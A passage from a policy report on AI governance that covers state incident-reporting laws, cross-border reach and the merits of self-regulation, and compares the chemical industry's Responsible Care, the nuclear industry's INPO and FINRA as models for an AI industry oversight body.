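| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | 15 days after discovery | Review the report and pass it on; the state can sue over violations |
| **CAISSI** | No legal deadline | Test the model if the company cooperates |
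| **Rival developers** | No legal deadline | Check whether their own agents have the same fault |

New York would probably know nearly two weeks before California. Both states may pass the report to federal agencies, but neither has to. They also keep these reports out of public records, so another hospital might learn nothing from them. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a federal group that brings AI developers and essential services together to share software vulnerabilities. This group could pass on a warning, but only if someone gave it the relevant facts.

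Government oversight also fails if the company refuses to stop its agents. Neither state law lets an official switch off a model. California could ask a court for an order under other laws, as it has done over Hugging Face, but even a fast court needs time to hear the case. The European Commission could restrict sales in Europe while the company kept using the model in its American offices. If the company had never sold the model in Europe, the AI Act might not apply.

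California may close this gap before Congress does. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom in November 2026 recommended giving the state emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap AI's use in improving itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. To use a shutdown power in time, the state would also need someone to report incidents like the one on Monday.

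The laws include provisions meant to connect the layers. Large developers must normally send both states a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. Either state can also accept an incident report made under an equally strict federal rule instead of a separate state report, though New York would still require a copy at the same time. Congress has not yet passed a law that would provide such a rule.

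### How far the layers reach China

The American state laws don't exempt foreign companies. RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Alibaba's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so it would have to follow the full rules if it trained a large enough model and offered it there. A smaller developer such as DeepSeek might fall below the threshold. New York would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or money in the US.

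EU rules cover more developers, because the EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one and the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from the rules for the most powerful models. The Commission could fine a Chinese developer or restrict its model, but people could keep running copies they had already downloaded. The first list of the code's signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

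Since 2023, China has required many developers to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, which focuses largely on the chatbots' output. The Chinese government can therefore control its developers, but it and American or European officials have no obligation to tell each other about a dangerous model. International talks would have to create that obligation.

### Whether self-regulation helps or delays the law

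Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the idea that private rules work best when a government threatens to impose its own. On this view, companies keep their promises because they fear stricter government rules. Lawmakers can also build on self-regulation. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that some did not report enough, and it made the practice compulsory.

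The opposing view is that voluntary promises give governments an excuse to delay regulation. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later Congress still has not passed any. After the accord in September 2026, Duball reported that the US would stick to self-regulation. Even California passed a weaker law than some legislators wanted. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 as a stricter version of SB 53.

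Both views can be true at once, because the threat of a law can lead companies to regulate themselves in order to make the law less likely. Suppose a law would cost the companies 100, and its chance of passing is 50 per cent if they do nothing but 20 per cent if they regulate themselves. Self-regulation then saves them an expected 30, so they will spend up to 30 on it.

Whether the public gains from self-regulation depends on how much harm the voluntary rules prevent. Suppose the law would prevent 100 units of harm. Without self-regulation, the expected benefit is 50 units. With it, there is a 20 per cent chance of the law's full benefit and an 80 per cent chance of whatever the voluntary rules achieve. Those rules must therefore prevent at least 37.5 units to leave the public no worse off. Rules that prevent 30 units would do some good but still leave the public worse off than if there were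 no self-regulation.

The accord has no danger threshold and no penalty, so it is unlikely to do even 37.5 per cent as much good as a strong law. But it doesn't seem to have discouraged Congress from legislating, since the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals both appeared within ten weeks of the signing. If the proposals fail because members of Congress decide that the companies' promises are enough, the accord will have done harm.

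Laws like SB 53 ease this trade-off by letting the state enforce a company's new voluntary promises. They would ease it more reliably if the company needed a regulator's consent before weakening its framework.

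## Self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and securities industries

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers regulated themselves long before AI companies tried it. They gave their self-regulatory bodies very different powers, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

### Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

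The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but set no standards for what those programmes had to achieve. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The Chemical Manufacturers Association could revoke a company's membership, but it had not expelled any company for breaking the program's codes when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was cautious about expelling members partly because of competition law.

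King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. Since 1987, US law has required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. The researchers used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry.

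Members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. Over six years, the gap adds up to about a third of a standard deviation. By another measure, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' sped up by less than 2.

The first of these gaps was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They therefore warned against concluding that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

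### Joining for cover

Members were also dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. This fits what economists call adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its makers least want. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a membership that makes it look like everyone else.

Suppose membership is worth 5 to a careful company and 8 to a careless one. Following the codes properly would cost the careless company 12 but the careful one only 1, because it already does most of what they require. If someone checks compliance, only the careful company joins. If nobody checks, the careless company can adopt the codes on paper for 1 and gain 7, while the careful one gains 4. Both then join, so outsiders can learn very little from membership about how careful a company is.

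Dirty companies may also have had better motives for joining, since they had the most to learn from other members. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because a scandal elsewhere in the industry could do them so much harm. King and Lenox found no evidence that clean companies were leaving.

Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, a simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, bringing its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure would not directly change how much the Louisiana plant polluted.

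The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of the average decline.

This result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted figures from the earlier version, members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, and non-members' fell by 2.6 per cent. The trade association could truthfully have advertised its members' progress, even if they would have done as well or better without the programme.

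### Fewer accidents and a safer reputation

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method, matching similar plants, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies $180 million a year in avoided losses.

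A likely explanation for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and gets into the news. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, who may not notice it for years.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the shares of other companies in the same line of business moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost these companies about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and after the programme started, almost nothing.

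The improvement was that accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies than before. Non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think openness explains this, because members gave thousands of plant tours and told neighbours about the risks in advance, so an accident came as less of a shock. They did not measure this outreach directly, and something else may have reassured investors in the 1990s.

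If they are right, the companies protected the reputation they shared without reducing the pollution that had helped to damage it.

### Outside certification

The trade association later made its checks stricter. From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors and renew their certificates every three years. But according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its pollution was below a set level.

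The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

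Certification may have had little left to add, because by 2002 US laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Even so, these results are a bad sign for the audits under the White House accord, which will not measure companies against an outside safety standard either.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The panel President Carter appointed to investigate recommended a new safety body, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the US belongs to INPO.

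INPO's founding chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee". Another accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) called the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. It includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants, who know what good work in a control room looks like. The team watches and interviews the operators and examines maintenance. It then discusses its findings privately with the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

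INPO shows the ratings to the other chief executives but does not publish them. At a closed annual meeting, its president has put up the results with the companies' names. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among people who knew that his plant endangered theirs. Peers praised the best performers in front of the group, and the worst had to explain how they would improve.

Poor ratings also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law requires every operator to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Operators therefore pay for some of the harm to outsiders, which gives them a financial reason to watch one another.

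INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure alone failed with managers who didn't care enough about their peers' opinion. INPO had criticised them for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and its top executives soon left.

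### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s most had none. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but INPO signed up the whole industry at about the same time, so there were no non-members for comparison.

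The absence of a second meltdown is only limited evidence that safety improved. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a warning that the NRC itself put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50 per cent. If that estimate was right and safety never improved, the chance of 40 years without a severe accident would still have been about 25 per cent.

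INPO and NRC inspectors also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

POGO complained mainly that the NRC had left too much to the industry, and quoted an NRC official who wrote in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". So a successful industry body can weaken the regulator it depends on if officials come to rely on inspections whose results the public never sees.

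INPO probably improved safety, because its inspections found specific faults and its members had strong reasons to fix them. But its record is evidence for peer inspection combined with insurance and a powerful regulator, and does not show that peer inspection would have worked alone.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which SAFA is modeled, was formed in 2007, when two older bodies that regulated US brokerage firms combined their work. It operates under a 1938 law that lets a brokers' association regulate its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

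Nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and carry on with the same business. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people, who generally have to pass an exam before they can work with customers.

FINRA examines firms at least once every four years, and more often if they pose more risk. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can bar people from the industry for refusing. OpenAI's outside assessors, by contrast, have to ask OpenAI for more access.

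**Penalties** rise from a private warning letter through fines and suspensions to expulsion. FINRA's guidelines recommend heavier penalties for repeat offenders and give credit to firms that report and correct their own mistakes. FINRA imposed fines of about $88 million in 2023 and around $60 million in 2024. In a typical recent year, it expelled a handful of firms and barred a few hundred people. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers it had harmed.

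Arbitration lets customers bring a claim against a firm without going to court. FINRA handles a few thousand new cases a year and can suspend a member that does not pay what the arbitrators award. A firm that FINRA has disciplined can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA does much of the daily work of regulating securities firms, mostly with money from the industry. The SEC, a government agency, inspects FINRA, can overturn its penalties and must approve most changes to its rules after a public comment period.

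Critics point out that this system has still missed enormous frauds. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor about Allen Stanford, but his fraud of about $7 billion did not collapse until 2009. Bernard Madoff, who had held senior positions in the industry's self-regulation, ran an even larger fraud while his firm was a member.

FINRA also leaves many offenders in the business. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were roughly five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs soon found new ones at firms that employed other offenders. A group of lawyers who represent investors calculated that about a third of the awards to investors who won their cases in 2013 went unpaid.

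Small firms complain about the cost of compliance, and the number of FINRA member firms has fallen by more than a third since 2007, though mergers and cheaper online trading also contributed. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to shut companies out of the market would face similar challenges.

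### The three industries and Ostrom's principles

These scores are rough judgements. Those for Responsible Care describe the 1990s, before outside certification.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | Partly: a known list of members, but most companies stayed out | Met: every operator belongs | Met: the law requires firms to join |
| **Rules that fit** | Partly: companies set their own targets, however easy | Met: detailed standards from people who run plants | Partly: small firms find many rules costly |
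| **A say for those bound** | Met for members | Met for members | Partly: firms elect some of the board, and the SEC consults the public |
| **Monitoring** | Missing: companies graded themselves | Met: peer inspection | Met: examinations and access to records |
| **Graduated sanctions** | Missing in practice | Met: private criticism, peer pressure, higher premiums, then the regulator | Met: from warning letters to expulsion |
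| **Cheap dispute settlement** | Missing: no arbiter | Partly: operators can contest findings in private | Met: hearings, appeals and arbitration |
| **Freedom to organise** | Partly: competition law discouraged penalties | Met: a presidential panel recommended it | Met: a federal law provides for it |
| **Nested layers** | Partly: federal pollution law applied, but did not enforce the codes | Met: the NRC can close a plant | Met: the SEC supervises |

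INPO and FINRA meet most of the principles, while Responsible Care, which has the weakest record, fully meets only one. This pattern is consistent with the studies of fisheries and forests, but three industries are far too few to separate the principles' effects from those of other differences between them. King's research, described in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, similarly found that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaigners, use impartial checks and give members a forum for changing the rules.

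### How AI companies compare

AI companies regulate themselves much as chemical companies do. They join agreements voluntarily and write their own targets, so a careless company can easily join just to look responsible. They also worry that going further would break competition law, and much of the harm they could cause would fall on outsiders.

The public knows far less about AI companies, however. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing to cut pollution, but only because both members and non-members had to report the same types of emissions to the government. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies have no comparable public register of incidents or near misses, so a programme that achieved nothing could look successful for years.

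Frontier AI companies resemble nuclear operators in their small number and shared vulnerability. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, 26 companies have reactors at 66 American sites. Even fewer companies build frontier AI.

Nuclear operators did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. Most were monopolies that sold electricity in their own regions at prices the government regulated, so an engineer who showed a visitor from another company how to prevent a fault was not helping a competitor. Anthropic, by contrast, kept evidence out of METR's report because the evidence might help rivals.

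INPO's approach can work in a competitive market. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to owners that sold their electricity on competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants did not get worse and may have improved. But the owners were not racing to build a more powerful reactor, and avoiding breakdowns makes a plant both safer and more profitable. An AI company may have to choose between finishing a safety test and releasing its model before its rivals do.

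The oil industry shows how hard it is for competing companies to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a similar institute, separate from their main lobbying group. In 2011 they founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobbying group. The center shares lessons and promotes outside audits, but it has no equivalent of INPO's ratings, which are linked to insurance.

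Brokerage firms compete for customers, as AI companies do, yet an industry body, FINRA, can police them because the law requires them all to join. A firm that follows a costly rule knows that its competitors must follow it too, and an expelled firm loses the right to deal with the public. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

FINRA can also often remedy harm with money, for example by ordering a firm to repay its customers. A body like SAFA would need FINRA's powers over its members, but would have to use them before a disaster, based on tests and near misses.
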